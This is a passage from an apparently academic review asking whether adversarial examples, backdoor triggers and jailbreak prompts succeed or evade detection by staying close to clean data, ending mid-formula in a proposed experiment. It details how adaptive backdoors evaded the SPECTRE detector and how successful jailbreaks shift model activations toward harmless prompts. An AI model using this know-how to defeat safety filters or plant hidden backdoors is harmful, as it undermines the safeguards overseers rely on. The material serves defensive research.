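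Perturbation size also complicates the comparison with other attacks. The full method's average signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255 per pixel, which is above the nominal limit of 16/255. An attack that strictly obeyed the limit would have a ratio of at least 24 decibels. Some of the new attack's advantage over pixel attacks may therefore come from a larger change. Shaar and colleagues credit its smooth, low-frequency perturbations, which survive resizing and rely less on the peculiarities of one architecture. Smoothness is a different explanation from closeness, although the decoder encourages both.

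*TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retrains part of a diffusion model for each image it attacks, using one loss term that rewards a wrong label and another that rewards similarity to the original. It then adds noise to the image for a few steps and uses the retrained model to remove it. With a ResNet-50 as surrogate, the average success rate on seven other networks was 75.1%, compared with 67.3% for DiffAttack. Xue, Zhang and colleagues take this as support for drawing adversarial examples from a realistic distribution. But DiffAttack also uses a diffusion model, and in the tests of Shaar and colleagues it transferred much worse than P2FA, which has no generator, so a model of natural images isn't enough by itself to make an attack transfer well.

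Xue and colleagues provide a second trade-off curve by varying the number of noising steps from 2 to 10. More steps raised the success rate and lowered the structural similarity to the original image. They measured success on MobileNet-v2, which was also the surrogate, so the curve shows white-box success rather than transfer. The curve also measures closeness to the original image in pixels, and an image can differ from its original and still be natural.

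The transfer figures need adjusting because they include images that the model already got wrong before the attack. CLIP mislabelled 30.6% of the unaltered images and 69.0% of those attacked using MobileNet-v2. If CLIP still mislabelled every image it had originally got wrong, the attack made it mislabel about 55% of the images it had labelled correctly. For LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, the same calculation gives about 18%.

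### Matching embeddings to fool vision-language models

Many attacks on models that describe images or answer questions about them use closeness as the objective. The attacker picks a target image and changes the source image until an open encoder, often CLIP, gives the two similar embeddings. The attacker hopes that a closed model will then describe the source as if it were the target. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% with such an attack on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, then among OpenAI's strongest models. It also notes that matching embeddings doesn't guarantee anything about what the altered image shows.

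A high success rate shows that an attack method works, but not that the examples with the closest match are the ones that succeed. The evidence on that is mostly about averages. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) compared successful and failed attacks on 12 models. On all 12, the clean source and target images were slightly more similar, on average, in the successful attacks. The paper presents this as an association only, which seems right. The similarity existed before the attack, so it measures how far the attack had to move the source image, not how close the altered image got to the target. The 12 results are also weaker evidence than they seem, since the paper tested the same adversarial images on every model.

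*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) studies prompts written inside images. It measures the distance between the embedding of the image and the embedding of the same words as plain text, then correlates that distance with attack success across font sizes and image transformations. Such a correlation could help an attacker choose a font size, but the attacker can't use it to predict which of two images in the same font will work. It may also largely reflect how legible the words are.

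A close embedding can also be misleading. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which an independent classifier recognised the target in 0% of the adversarial images, while images generated from their embeddings showed it 64% of the time. The embeddings therefore contained the target, but a change that adds the target's features in one network may not add them in another. The paper proposes testing such attacks with classifiers from outside CLIP's family and using real mixtures of the source and target images as a reference.

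Whether an attack transfers may depend more on how similar the two models are than on how close the adversarial example is to clean data. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks on internal representations transferred between vision-language models only if the models arranged images in very similar ways. Few pairs of models did so at the point where image features enter the language model.

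### Can anyone predict which attacks will transfer?

In *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict transfer from how similar two networks' features are on clean data. They made a two-dimensional map of the surrogate's features, projected the other network's features onto it, and measured how far apart the two sets of points were on a scale from 0 to 1. They attacked five networks on three datasets with FGSM and reported a moderate correlation (0.56) between feature similarity and successful transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) proposes a similar prediction for jailbreak prompts.

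Dale and colleagues appear to have interpreted that result backwards. Distance on the map was negatively correlated with the second network's accuracy under attack, so smaller distances went with higher accuracy, which means less successful attacks. The paper defines low accuracy as success when describing the method, but treats high accuracy as success when interpreting the main plot.

Correcting the sign doesn't produce a finding that similar features prevent transfer, because most of the correlation comes from differences between the datasets. These figures are calculated from the individual results that they list:

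| Dataset | Network pairs | Average distance | Average accuracy under attack | Correlation within the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI-Score (objects on varied backgrounds) | 17 | 0.27 | 93% | 0.39 |
| RESISC45 (aerial photographs) | 16 | 0.46 | 72% | 0.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 20 | 0.69 | 37% | −0.14 |

A positive correlation within a dataset would support the original claim. Only SI-Score shows a noticeable one, and with 17 pairs it could easily be due to chance. Even a strong correlation would have supported only the premise that shared features help transfer, because the experiment doesn't measure how close adversarial examples are to clean data.

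Borji tested whether closeness predicts transfer for individual images. The attack was again the inverted one, so an image transfers if a second network also labels it correctly. Borji made the images on a ResNet-18, ranked them by Mahalanobis distance to clean data in that network, and checked whether the closest images were the ones a VGG-11 also labelled correctly.

| Euclidean change to the image | VGG-11 keeps the label | AUROC of closeness as a predictor |
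|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 97% | 0.73 |
| 8 | 64% | About 0.5 |
| 16 | 49% | 0.39 |

Closeness predicted transfer fairly well at the smallest change, 2.5, but became useless as the change grew, and the relationship finally reversed. The reversal is probably more reliable than the result at 2.5. The tests used 200 images, and only about seven failed to transfer at 2.5, so that AUROC could easily be off by 0.1 or more. At a change of 16, roughly half failed. Even the smallest change exceeds what a budget of 8/255 per pixel allows, which is a Euclidean change of at most 1.7 on images of this size.

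An ordinary attacker wants a wrong label, so the scoring reverses. At a change of 2.5, the second network tended to mislabel the images farthest from clean data, so closeness would have an AUROC of 0.27 as a predictor of ordinary success. At a change of 16, the AUROC would be 0.61. The first network still labeled all of these images correctly, so they aren't ordinary adversarial examples, and ranking ordinary attacks by closeness might give different results.

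## Evidence from backdoor triggers and jailbreak prompts

Researchers have also measured closeness to clean data and attack success for backdoors in image classifiers and jailbreaks of language models, which work quite differently from small changes to an image.

A model with a backdoor labels clean images correctly, but it assigns a target class chosen by the attacker to any image that contains a trigger, such as a small coloured patch. To plant a backdoor, an attacker usually adds some images with the trigger and the wrong label to the training data. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class.

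Results on backdoors carry over only partly to ordinary adversarial examples, for two reasons. First, a backdoor attacker helps shape the feature space, because the network learns its features from the poisoned data. Comparing two backdoors therefore usually means comparing two networks with different feature spaces. Second, defenders often search the training data for poisoned images, so a detection rate may be measured on different images from the ones used later in the attack.

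### A separate cluster of poisoned images

When a network trains on poisoned data, the poisoned images and the clean images of the target class tend to form separate clusters in the penultimate layer. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found this pattern for six existing attacks and suggested two reasons. The network may learn a trigger signal so strong that it overrides everything else in the image, and clean images lack that signal. Or it may learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to its ordinary features, so nothing draws the two groups together. Either way, a triggered image can get the target label without resembling the target class, like image D in the toy example.

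Several detectors assume that this separation always occurs. They cluster the training images of each class and remove the suspicious cluster, and the defender then retrains the network on the remaining images.

Qi and colleagues weakened the separation between poisoned and clean images in feature space in three ways. They kept the correct labels on some images with the trigger, so the network could no longer rely on the trigger alone. They used fainter or partial triggers in the training data and saved the full trigger for the attack. They also varied the training triggers from image to image so that the poisoned images would scatter. They applied these changes to two older attacks to create Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch.

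They measured separation with the silhouette score. If a point is on average $a$ away from its own group and $b$ away from the other group, its score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the average over all points is near 0 when the groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images. SPECTRE was the strongest of the four detectors they tested.

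| Attack | Silhouette score | Success rate | Poisoned images removed by SPECTRE | Success rate after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six existing attacks | 0.26–0.47 | 89–99.9% | 96–100% | 1–8% |
| Adap-Blend | 0.11 | 76.5% | 7% | 69% |
| Adap-Patch | 0.09 | 97.5% | 0% | 95% |

Adap-Patch combines the smallest separation between poisoned and clean images with a very high success rate, so a backdoor doesn't have to give up stealth for attack success. Although SPECTRE failed, Qi and colleagues still found a difference between the two groups' features when they fitted a linear boundary using the true labels. The difference was much smaller than for the older attacks.

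They also varied the number of correctly labelled trigger images in Adap-Blend and kept the number of mislabelled ones at 150:

| Correctly labelled trigger images | Success rate | Removed by SPECTRE | Success rate after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 67% | 9% |
| 100 | 84% | 37% | 38% |
| 150 | 77% | 7% | 69% |
| 200 | 74% | 0% | 78% |
| 300 | 66% | 0% | 58% |
| 450 | 57% | 0% | 63% |

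As the attack became harder to detect, its success rate fell steadily. Its success rate after the defence rose at first, because SPECTRE removed fewer of the poisoned images. Beyond 200 correctly labelled triggered images, SPECTRE no longer detected the attack, so adding more only weakened the backdoor. The drop in success need not come from closeness itself, since training on more triggered images with correct labels directly teaches the network to ignore the trigger.

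In another comparison, success and stealth improved together. When the training images carried the full trigger, like the test images, Adap-Blend succeeded 52% of the time and SPECTRE removed 28% of the poisoned images. When the training images carried weaker, varied triggers instead, success rose to 77% and removal fell to 7%. However, SPECTRE examined training images with a weak trigger, while success was measured on test images with the full one, so the images that were hard to detect were not the ones that fooled the network.

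Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) give another example of reduced separation in *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification*. Their attack changes only the network's output layer and gives triggered images features that lie between classes. They sorted images into two clusters and scored how well the clusters matched the true division into clean and poisoned, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. On CIFAR-10, their attack scored 0.48 and succeeded 100% of the time, while two older attacks scored 0.74 and 0.99 and succeeded 98% and 99% of the time. On a dataset with 200 classes, their poisoned images were again harder to separate from clean ones (0.40, compared with 1.00 for both older attacks), but the attack succeeded slightly less often (94%, compared with 98% and 99%).

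### Ten backdoors in 76 configurations

In October 2026, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues published *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, a much broader comparison of ten backdoor attacks on four image datasets. They ran nine attacks at two poisoning rates (the share of training images that the attacker alters) and the tenth, which needs no training data, once per dataset. This gave 76 configurations, all on a ResNet-18.

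For each one, they measured "footprints", or detectable differences between clean and backdoored behaviour, in the image, the penultimate-layer features and the network's weights. They then ranked the configurations by each measure and correlated the rankings. Within a dataset, the average correlation between image footprints and feature footprints was −0.09. An attack that barely changes the image is therefore no more likely than others to stay close to clean data in feature space. For example, BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colour levels, had the smallest image footprint of the ten, but six of the others had smaller feature footprints.

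The correlation estimate is imprecise because configurations of the same attack resemble each other. When Tajalli and colleagues pooled the datasets and accounted for this similarity, they found a correlation of −0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.24. The interval rules out a strong positive correlation but not a weak one.

Adap-Patch on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, had the smallest feature footprint of any configuration, but the attack succeeded only 41.6% of the time. Configurations with success rates near 100% had larger feature footprints. This trade-off was almost absent for image footprints.

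Results from a second network show how misleading a small shift in feature space can be. The table compares eight of the attacks on CIFAR-10. "Shift" measures how far triggered test images move from clean ones along the feature directions that separate the classes. Its scale may differ between networks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Attack | ResNet-18: shift | ResNet-18: success | Vision transformer: shift | Vision transformer: success |
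|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 1.91 | 99.8% | 0.02 | 3.5% |
| WaNet | 1.83 | 98.5% | 0.29 | 22.1% |
| Adap-Patch | 0.77 | 30.1% | 0.61 | 23.4% |
| Adap-Blend | 1.15 | 53.9% | 1.20 | 83.5% |
| Grond | 1.82 | 92.9% | 2.11 | 100% |
| Blend | 2.05 | 99.8% | 2.64 | 99.0% |
| BadNets | 2.01 | 100% | 2.72 | 100% |
| Narcissus | 2.23 | 100% | 3.43 | 100% |

On the vision transformer, BppAttack looks almost indistinguishable from clean data, but only because the network never learned the backdoor. On both networks, ranking the attacks by shift gives nearly the same order as ranking them by success, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.93.

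Some of that agreement probably comes from how the shift is measured. The near-zero shift for a failed attack suggests that triggered images are compared with clean images of all classes. If so, a working backdoor produces a large shift just by sending images from every class to one class, as in the earlier ten-class example with dogs. The silhouette score, which Tajalli and colleagues calculated on the poisoned training images, still has a rank correlation of 0.81 with success on the vision transformer. Among these eight attacks, then, those closer to clean data tended to fail.

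### What remains after removing the failures

Weak attacks don't account for all the differences in closeness. Tajalli and colleagues removed the 15 configurations with success rates below 60%, then all 25 below 80%. The ranking of attacks by feature footprint barely changed (Kendall's rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.91), and Adap-Patch stayed first.

Only one Adap-Patch configuration survived the stricter cut, so they trained it 14 more times with different random seeds and target classes. Thirteen of the 15 runs reached a success rate of at least 80%, and the weakest reached 71.5%. By two of three feature measures, every run was closer to clean data than all 28 models backdoored with four other attacks. One was the silhouette score. The other compares the poisoned images from each original class with the clean images of the target class:

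$$\frac{S_{\text{clean}} + S_{\text{poisoned}}}{M},$$

where each $S$ is the average distance of a group's points from their centre and $M$ is the distance between the two centres. A high value means that the groups overlap. Adap-Patch scored between 1.42 and 10.76, and the best of the other models scored 0.73.

Adap-Patch was no closer to clean data than the others by the third measure, the shift from the previous table. This measure uses test images with the full trigger, while the other two use training images with the weakened one. The measures also gave conflicting results when the poisoning rate changed. On CIFAR-10, lowering the rate from 5% to 0.3% raised Adap-Patch's success from 30% to 92%. The more successful version was closer to clean data by silhouette score, which fell from 0.25 to 0.05, but farther away by shift, which rose from 0.77 to 1.91. Across both adaptive attacks and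 all four datasets, the more successful of the two versions had the lower silhouette score in five of eight cases, so there is no consistent pattern.

Both measures that favour Adap-Patch also come from t-SNE maps, which distort distances. When Tajalli and colleagues recalculated the overlap measure on the full features, the new rankings correlated with the t-SNE rankings at only 0.52, 0.53 and 0.84 on three datasets. The gap between Adap-Patch and the other attacks is large enough that it may well remain on the full features, and Qi and colleagues' silhouette scores also support it. The exact order of the attacks is uncertain.

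### Do smaller footprints help against detectors?

Tajalli and colleagues tested the attacks against ten defences on two datasets. A simple correlation between footprint and evasion would be hard to interpret, because both may depend on the dataset and on how well the backdoor works. They therefore used regression to predict each footprint from the dataset and the attack's success rate before any defence, and kept the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted values. They did the same for each defence's results and correlated the two sets of residuals. In effect, they tested whether, among attacks that succeed equally often on the same dataset, those with smaller footprints evade a defence more often.

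No single footprint predicted evasion of all ten defences. Feature footprints were most closely associated with the results of detectors that look for unusual features or samples, image footprints with those of defences that try to reconstruct the trigger, and weight footprints with those of defences that repair the network.

This regression is some of the better evidence that closeness in feature space makes an attack stealthier, because it accounts for weak attacks. But it applies only to detectors that test for the relevant difference. It also doesn't support the claim about attack success, because it controls for differences in success instead of explaining them.

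### How jailbreaks differ

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. The attacker usually has no perturbation budget and can rewrite the request completely. The model outputs a free-form answer instead of a label, and researchers often use another language model to judge whether the attack succeeded.

Closeness also has a different meaning for jailbreaks, because ordinary prompts include both harmless and openly harmful requests. Researchers measure whether a jailbreak's activations lie nearer to those of the harmless requests. If the model refuses requests because its activations mark them as harmful, then a jailbreak succeeds in large part because its activations resemble those of harmless requests. Similarly, in the network-traffic experiments described earlier, the classifier under attack was also the detector.

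The main analyses date from 2024 and used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, far less capable than today's.

### Where jailbreak prompts land

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, used 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts to find the main directions of variation in each model's last hidden layer. They then ran three automated attacks (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) on another 100 harmful requests. The table shows how far the average attack prompt lay from the centre of the harmless prompts, measured along the line between the harmless and harmful centres. Each cell gives the distance for failed attacks first, then for successful ones.

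| Model | Original requests | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85.0 | 72.6 / 45.5 | 74.9 / 46.1 | 37.5 / 28.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.1 | 49.3 / 27.9 | 38.9 / 29.2 | 26.7 / 24.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.4 | 41.7 / 39.4 | 44.7 / 35.1 | 29.3 / 27.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 71.5 | 40.7 / 38.3 | 61.0 / 43.5 | 33.9 / 35.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.5 | 39.0 / 31.7 | – / 18.3 | 15.7 / 17.2 |

On the three Llama models, successful prompts were closer to the harmless centre than failed ones for every attack. On Gemma and Vicuna, the same was true for every attack except PAIR. Lin and colleagues attribute the Gemma result to its poor separation of harmful from harmless prompts. Some of the averages are based on very few prompts, since PAIR succeeded only six times on each Llama-2 model and AutoDAN succeeded once on Llama-3.

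Position is a much worse guide to success when comparing different attacks. On all five models, PAIR's failed prompts were closer to the harmless centre than GCG's successful ones, yet GCG succeeded more often. On Llama-2-7B, for example, GCG succeeded 40 times out of 100, compared with 6 for PAIR. One possible reason is that a rewritten request may be close to the harmless group because it no longer asks for anything harmful. Such a prompt would still fail, because the researchers counted irrelevant answers as failures.

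They also tested versions of GCG and AutoDAN that pushed prompts towards the harmless side, this time on 520 requests:

| Model | GCG | GCG with push | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41% | 69% | 13% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B | 26% | 62% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 57% | 74% | 2% | 9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 99.6% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 62% | 81% | 60% | 46% |

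GCG's success rose considerably on every model where there was room for improvement, which suggests that moving prompts towards harmless ones helps at least some attacks. AutoDAN benefited little and did worse on Gemma, which the researchers attribute to its reliance on random search. Moving a prompt also didn't guarantee success. On Llama-2-7B, the moved prompts that failed were on average 32.6 from the harmless centre, closer than the successful prompts of ordinary GCG at 45.5.

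The push didn't make the attack stealthier against a filter that flags improbable strings of words. The filter caught 99 of 100 ordinary GCG prompts and 98 of 100 pushed ones, but none of AutoDAN's prompts, with or without the push. The push had mixed effects on transfer. For GCG prompts built on Llama-2-7B, it raised the success rate on Vicuna from 8% to 15% but lowered it on GPT-3.5 from 30% to 24%.

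### Jailbreak types that break the pattern

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared 25 types of jailbreak on four models, using 352 harmful requests. They found a "harmfulness direction" in each model by averaging the difference in activations between harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. They then measured how strongly the activations at the end of successful jailbreak prompts pointed in that direction.

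Most of the effective jailbreak types were less aligned with the harmfulness direction than the plain requests, although the reduction was much smaller on one model, MPT-7B. The size of the reduction didn't correspond to the success rate. A type that mixes the request with poetry tasks produced one of the largest reductions but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna-13B and 30% on Qwen-14B. A role-play type produced a fairly small reduction on Qwen-14B but succeeded 97% of the time.

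Ball and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, and they measured only successful prompts from jailbreak types that worked reasonably well. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Lin and colleagues, who compared successes with failures within each attack. Both studies found that position is a weak predictor of which *kind* of jailbreak will work.

A separate experiment shows that activations do affect whether a jailbreak succeeds. For each jailbreak type, the team calculated the average change it causes in the activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed other jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. On average, at most 14% of those jailbreaks still worked, compared with 57–71% after subtracting a random change of the same size. Subtracting one type's change usually worked against the other types, so different jailbreaks seem to have something in common.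 The shared feature may not be apparent harmlessness, since the experiment didn't move prompts along the harmfulness direction.

In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) trained simple classifiers (probes) to distinguish harmful from safe requests using a model's activations, then tested them on successful prompts from seven jailbreak methods across five Llama and Vicuna models. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most of these prompts as safe. But on Llama-2-7B, the probes were highly accurate on ordinary requests only from about the tenth layer onwards, so the early-layer results are weak evidence.

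In the last layers of Llama-2-7B, the probes still classified prompts from three of the methods as safe, but classified those from AutoDAN and PAIR as harmful. These jailbreaks had succeeded anyway, so a prompt can work even if the probes classify it as harmful in the last layers. The PAIR result conflicts with the averages of Lin and colleagues, which put PAIR's prompts nearer to the harmless centre than those of the other two attacks on the same model. The two teams used different reference prompts and measures, and six successful PAIR prompts are too few to resolve the conflict.

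The timing of the measurement may explain some of the exceptions. He and colleagues found that models sometimes began with a refusal and then answered the harmful request. In one such case, the activations looked harmful during the first words of the reply but not later. A measurement at the end of the prompt would miss that change. They also report correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between the probe readings and the activity of a few attention heads (components that pass information between words) involved in refusing or complying. Both are internal measurements, so the correlations don't show how well closeness to harmless prompts predicts attack success.

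## The experiment that would establish the link

Almost none of the studies so far varied only closeness in feature space. Borji's penalty sweep came nearest, but its attack was designed to keep the original label and already succeeded every time without the penalty. A similar experiment on ordinary attacks would need a setting where they sometimes fail without the penalty, so that the success rate could rise or fall. Researchers could run it with existing attacks, detectors and datasets.

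### Two hypotheses and one distance

The inference from closeness to a better attack contains two hypotheses, which need separate tests:

- Stealth: at the same budget and on the same images, moving adversarial examples closer to clean data lowers the detection rate.
- Success: under the same conditions, moving them closer raises the attack success rate.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers should define the quantity they want to estimate before they compare success rates. They discuss a jailbreak study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for GCG. The study generated 392 responses to each request with its own method and counted the most promising one, but generated only one response with GCG. Extra attempts raise the success rate even if the method is no better. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*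 (2026) calculates that an attack with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once in 90 independent tries about 60% of the time. Restarting an image attack from several random points has the same effect, so every condition in the experiment should get the same number of starts.

The researchers also have to choose in advance which distance to measure. Distance to the predicted class is awkward because a failed attack has no wrongly predicted class. They can avoid this problem with a targeted attack, assigning each image a random target class and measuring the distance to clean data of that class whether or not the attack succeeds. For successful examples, this is the distance to the predicted class.

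A reasonable main measure is Mahalanobis distance in the penultimate layer, calculated from all the features rather than a two-dimensional plot. The researchers should also record the other distances and repeat the measurements in an encoder that the attack didn't use, such as CLIP.

### What else changes with distance

A confounder affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) gives a medical example. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded for 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive treatment succeeded for 83% of another 350. But surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones and large ones. The less invasive treatment had the higher overall rate because doctors used it more often on the easier cases.

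The perturbation budget can mislead in the same way, since a larger budget usually raises success and also moves the features farther from clean data. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering poisoned data, reports such a pattern for five attacks, with poisoned samples lying farther from clean ones when the attack was stronger.

The choice of attack algorithm affects success rates even at a fixed perturbation budget. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on the same 1,000 images, with the same surrogate (a ResNet-50) and a budget of 16/255. On average, 12 other networks and defended systems misclassified about 22% of the images from BIM and about 65% of those from GRA, a newer attack. If GRA's examples also lay closer to clean data, comparing the two attacks would not separate the effect of closeness from the effects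 of GRA's other differences.

Success also depends on the model. BIM fooled the ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of the images, so a closeness term could hardly have raised its success on that model. It fooled a vision transformer on 7.5% of them.

Finally, some images are easier to attack than others. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, used 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. For about half of them, ordinary noise or a change in contrast, within a fairly loose size limit, made at least one network misclassify the image. Images whose adversarial versions fooled more networks also tended to need smaller changes. Those adversarial versions probably stay closer to their originals in feature space too, so in a mixed set of images, closeness could correlate with attack success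 without causing it.

Random sampling doesn't fully solve this. When Ozbulak and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 of their images at random, the transfer rate between two networks differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between draws. Two attacks tested on different images could therefore differ by several points just because of the choice of images.

### A reversal in numbers

The following made-up results show how badly a confounder can distort the comparison. Each cell gives the number of successful attacks and the number of attempts.

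| Budget | Close to clean data | Far from clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 120 of 400 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| High | 95 of 100 (95%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Both together | 215 of 500 (43%) | 380 of 500 (76%) |

Close examples succeed more often than far ones at each budget, but much less often in the pooled data. This is because 80% of the close examples come from the low budget, where most attacks fail, and 80% of the far ones come from the high budget. Weighting the two budgets equally removes this distortion and gives success rates of 62.5% for close examples and 55% for far ones. With other numbers, pooling could also make closeness look helpful when it isn't.

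Researchers can adjust for confounders they have measured, as Tajalli and colleagues did in their regression on backdoors. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of attacks on language models, makes a similar adjustment to the success rates of different types of attack. The raw rates also reflect which model and difficulty level people used each type on, so the study estimates what the rates would be if the type didn't depend on either. Adjustment can't account for a confounder nobody has thought of, but an experiment can, because the researchers set the closeness themselves.

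### Why successful examples aren't enough

Leaving out failed attacks can also distort a comparison of detection rates, because two versions of an attack may succeed on different images.

Suppose 100 images are easy to attack and 100 are hard. A detector flags 20% of the adversarial examples made from easy images and 60% of those made from hard ones. The attacker then adds a strong pull towards clean data, which makes the attack fail on 80 of the hard images but doesn't change whether the detector flags any given example.

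| Attack | Successes | Flagged | Detection rate among successes | Undetected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 200 | 80 | 40% | 60% |
| Strong pull | 120 | 32 | 27% | 44% |

The pull lowers the detection rate only by removing the examples that were easiest to detect, which makes the attack look stealthier than it is. The undetected success rate shows the harm to the attack because it counts every attempt. Comparing detection only on the 120 images that both versions flip also avoids the misreading, since the detection rate on those images is 27% with or without the pull.

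Filtering can change results in real data too. Tajalli and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between backdoors' footprints in feature space and in the network's weights. The correlation fell to 0.29 when they left out configurations with success rates below 60%, so they suspect that part of it came from how well the backdoors worked.

### Changing only the closeness term

The core of the experiment is one attack, run on the same images with the same targets, budget, starting points and number of steps. Let $L_t$ be a loss that is low when the network gives the target label, and $d_t$ the distance to clean data of the target class. At each step, PGD moves the pixels against the direction

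$$\frac{\nabla L_t}{\|\nabla L_t\|} + \lambda\,\frac{\nabla d_t}{\|\nabla d_t\|}$$

and then pulls the image back inside the budget. Dividing each gradient by its length gives $\lambda$ the same meaning in every network. At $\lambda = 0$ this is an ordinary attack. Positive values attract the features to clean data of the target class, and negative values repel them. Seven levels would be enough to show a trend, for example −1, −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

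An attack can succeed even with repulsion, as the point at (12, 0) in the toy example shows. If closeness helps, results should improve steadily from repulsion to attraction. If results get worse in both directions, the extra term is probably just interfering with the attack.

The researchers should first check that the measured distance falls as $\lambda$ rises while the size of the pixel change stays about the same. They also need a setting where the ordinary attack succeeds perhaps 50 to 80% of the time, such as attacking an adversarially trained network or transferring the attack to another model. They can choose the budget with a pilot on separate images.

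Attacks with the same number of steps can require different amounts of computation, because some use several forward and backward passes through the network per step. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts every pass. It also reports that different implementations of the same attack can give very different results, so the researchers should run every level from the same code. Here the distance gradient requires an extra backward pass, so they should rerun the ordinary attack with twice as many steps. If that removes any advantage of the closeness term on the network under attack, the term was only helping an imperfect optimiser.

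Two controls would show whether closeness itself is responsible. The simpler one is random noise of equal size. Borji scaled noise for each image to the Euclidean size of the attack's change, then clipped the noisy images to the valid pixel range, which makes the noise slightly smaller than intended. When the changes were largest, a second network still recognised 49% of the attacked images but only 15% of the noisy ones, so size alone did not predict the effect well. The second control shuffles the attack's own changes among the pixels. It would be a better match for an attack with a per-pixel cap, because it preserves both the largest change to any pixel and the Euclidean size, apart from clipping.

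The other control is a placebo pull. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 512 features but only ten class scores, so the features can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any score. The researchers move along such directions from the centre of the target class to a point far from all clean data, then pull the adversarial examples towards that point instead of towards the centre. Both points have exactly the same scores, so a difference in target scores can't explain any difference between the two pulls. Zhou and colleagues used similar logic on artificial data when they varied the spread of the features but kept the distance to the decision boundary fixed. Real images may not be able to reach some placebo points, so the researchers would have to check how close the examples got.

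### Detectors, attackers and unseen models

A pull measured by Mahalanobis distance is already an attack on a Mahalanobis detector for the same layer. The stealth hypothesis needs a wider test, with at least four detectors:

- a Mahalanobis detector for the same layer, fitted on clean images that the attacker never used
- a Mahalanobis detector for an earlier layer
- a detector that uses CLIP embeddings
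- a detector that uses the pixels, for example their frequency spectra.

Each threshold should give a 5% false-positive rate on clean images not used to fit the detector. With 1,000 such images, the standard error of that rate is about 0.7 percentage points.

The detector-unaware attacker uses only the formula above. The detector-aware attacker also lowers the tested detector's score, preferably with the methods of Bryniarski and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even a perfect optimiser can fail if the loss is a poor proxy for success, so it is worth checking on a few images that lower loss goes with undetected successes.

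To measure transfer, the researchers would test the same images on several networks of different types that were not used in the attack. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, because real attackers often have to do that and some studies skip it. A lossless format such as PNG would avoid further changes from compression.

People should also look at a sample of the images from each level, because a strong pull might make some of the new labels correct. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for this kind of scoring problem in jailbreak research. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

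$$\mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of true successes that the scoring counts and FPR is the share of failures that it counts by mistake. Suppose that the true rate is 50% at every level and the scoring catches every true success. If it also counts 20% of the failures at the strongest pull but none at $\lambda = 0$, the measured rates are 60% and 50%. The pull then seems to help although it doesn't.

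For every level of $\lambda$, the results should include the success rate, the detection rate among successes and the undetected success rate, separately for each budget, network, detector and type of attacker.

### Analysis and sample size

Because every level uses the same images, the analysis can compare each image with itself. The standard method for two levels is McNemar's test, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes for comparing two classifiers. It ignores images with the same outcome at both levels. If $b$ images succeed only with the pull and $c$ only without it, the test statistic is

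$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

Suppose the pull raises success from 800 to 850 out of 1,000 images, with $b = 90$ and $c = 40$. The statistic is then 19.2, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Logistic regression can handle all levels and networks at once. If $p$ is the probability that the attack on image $i$ succeeds against model $m$, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_\lambda + u_i + v_m,$$

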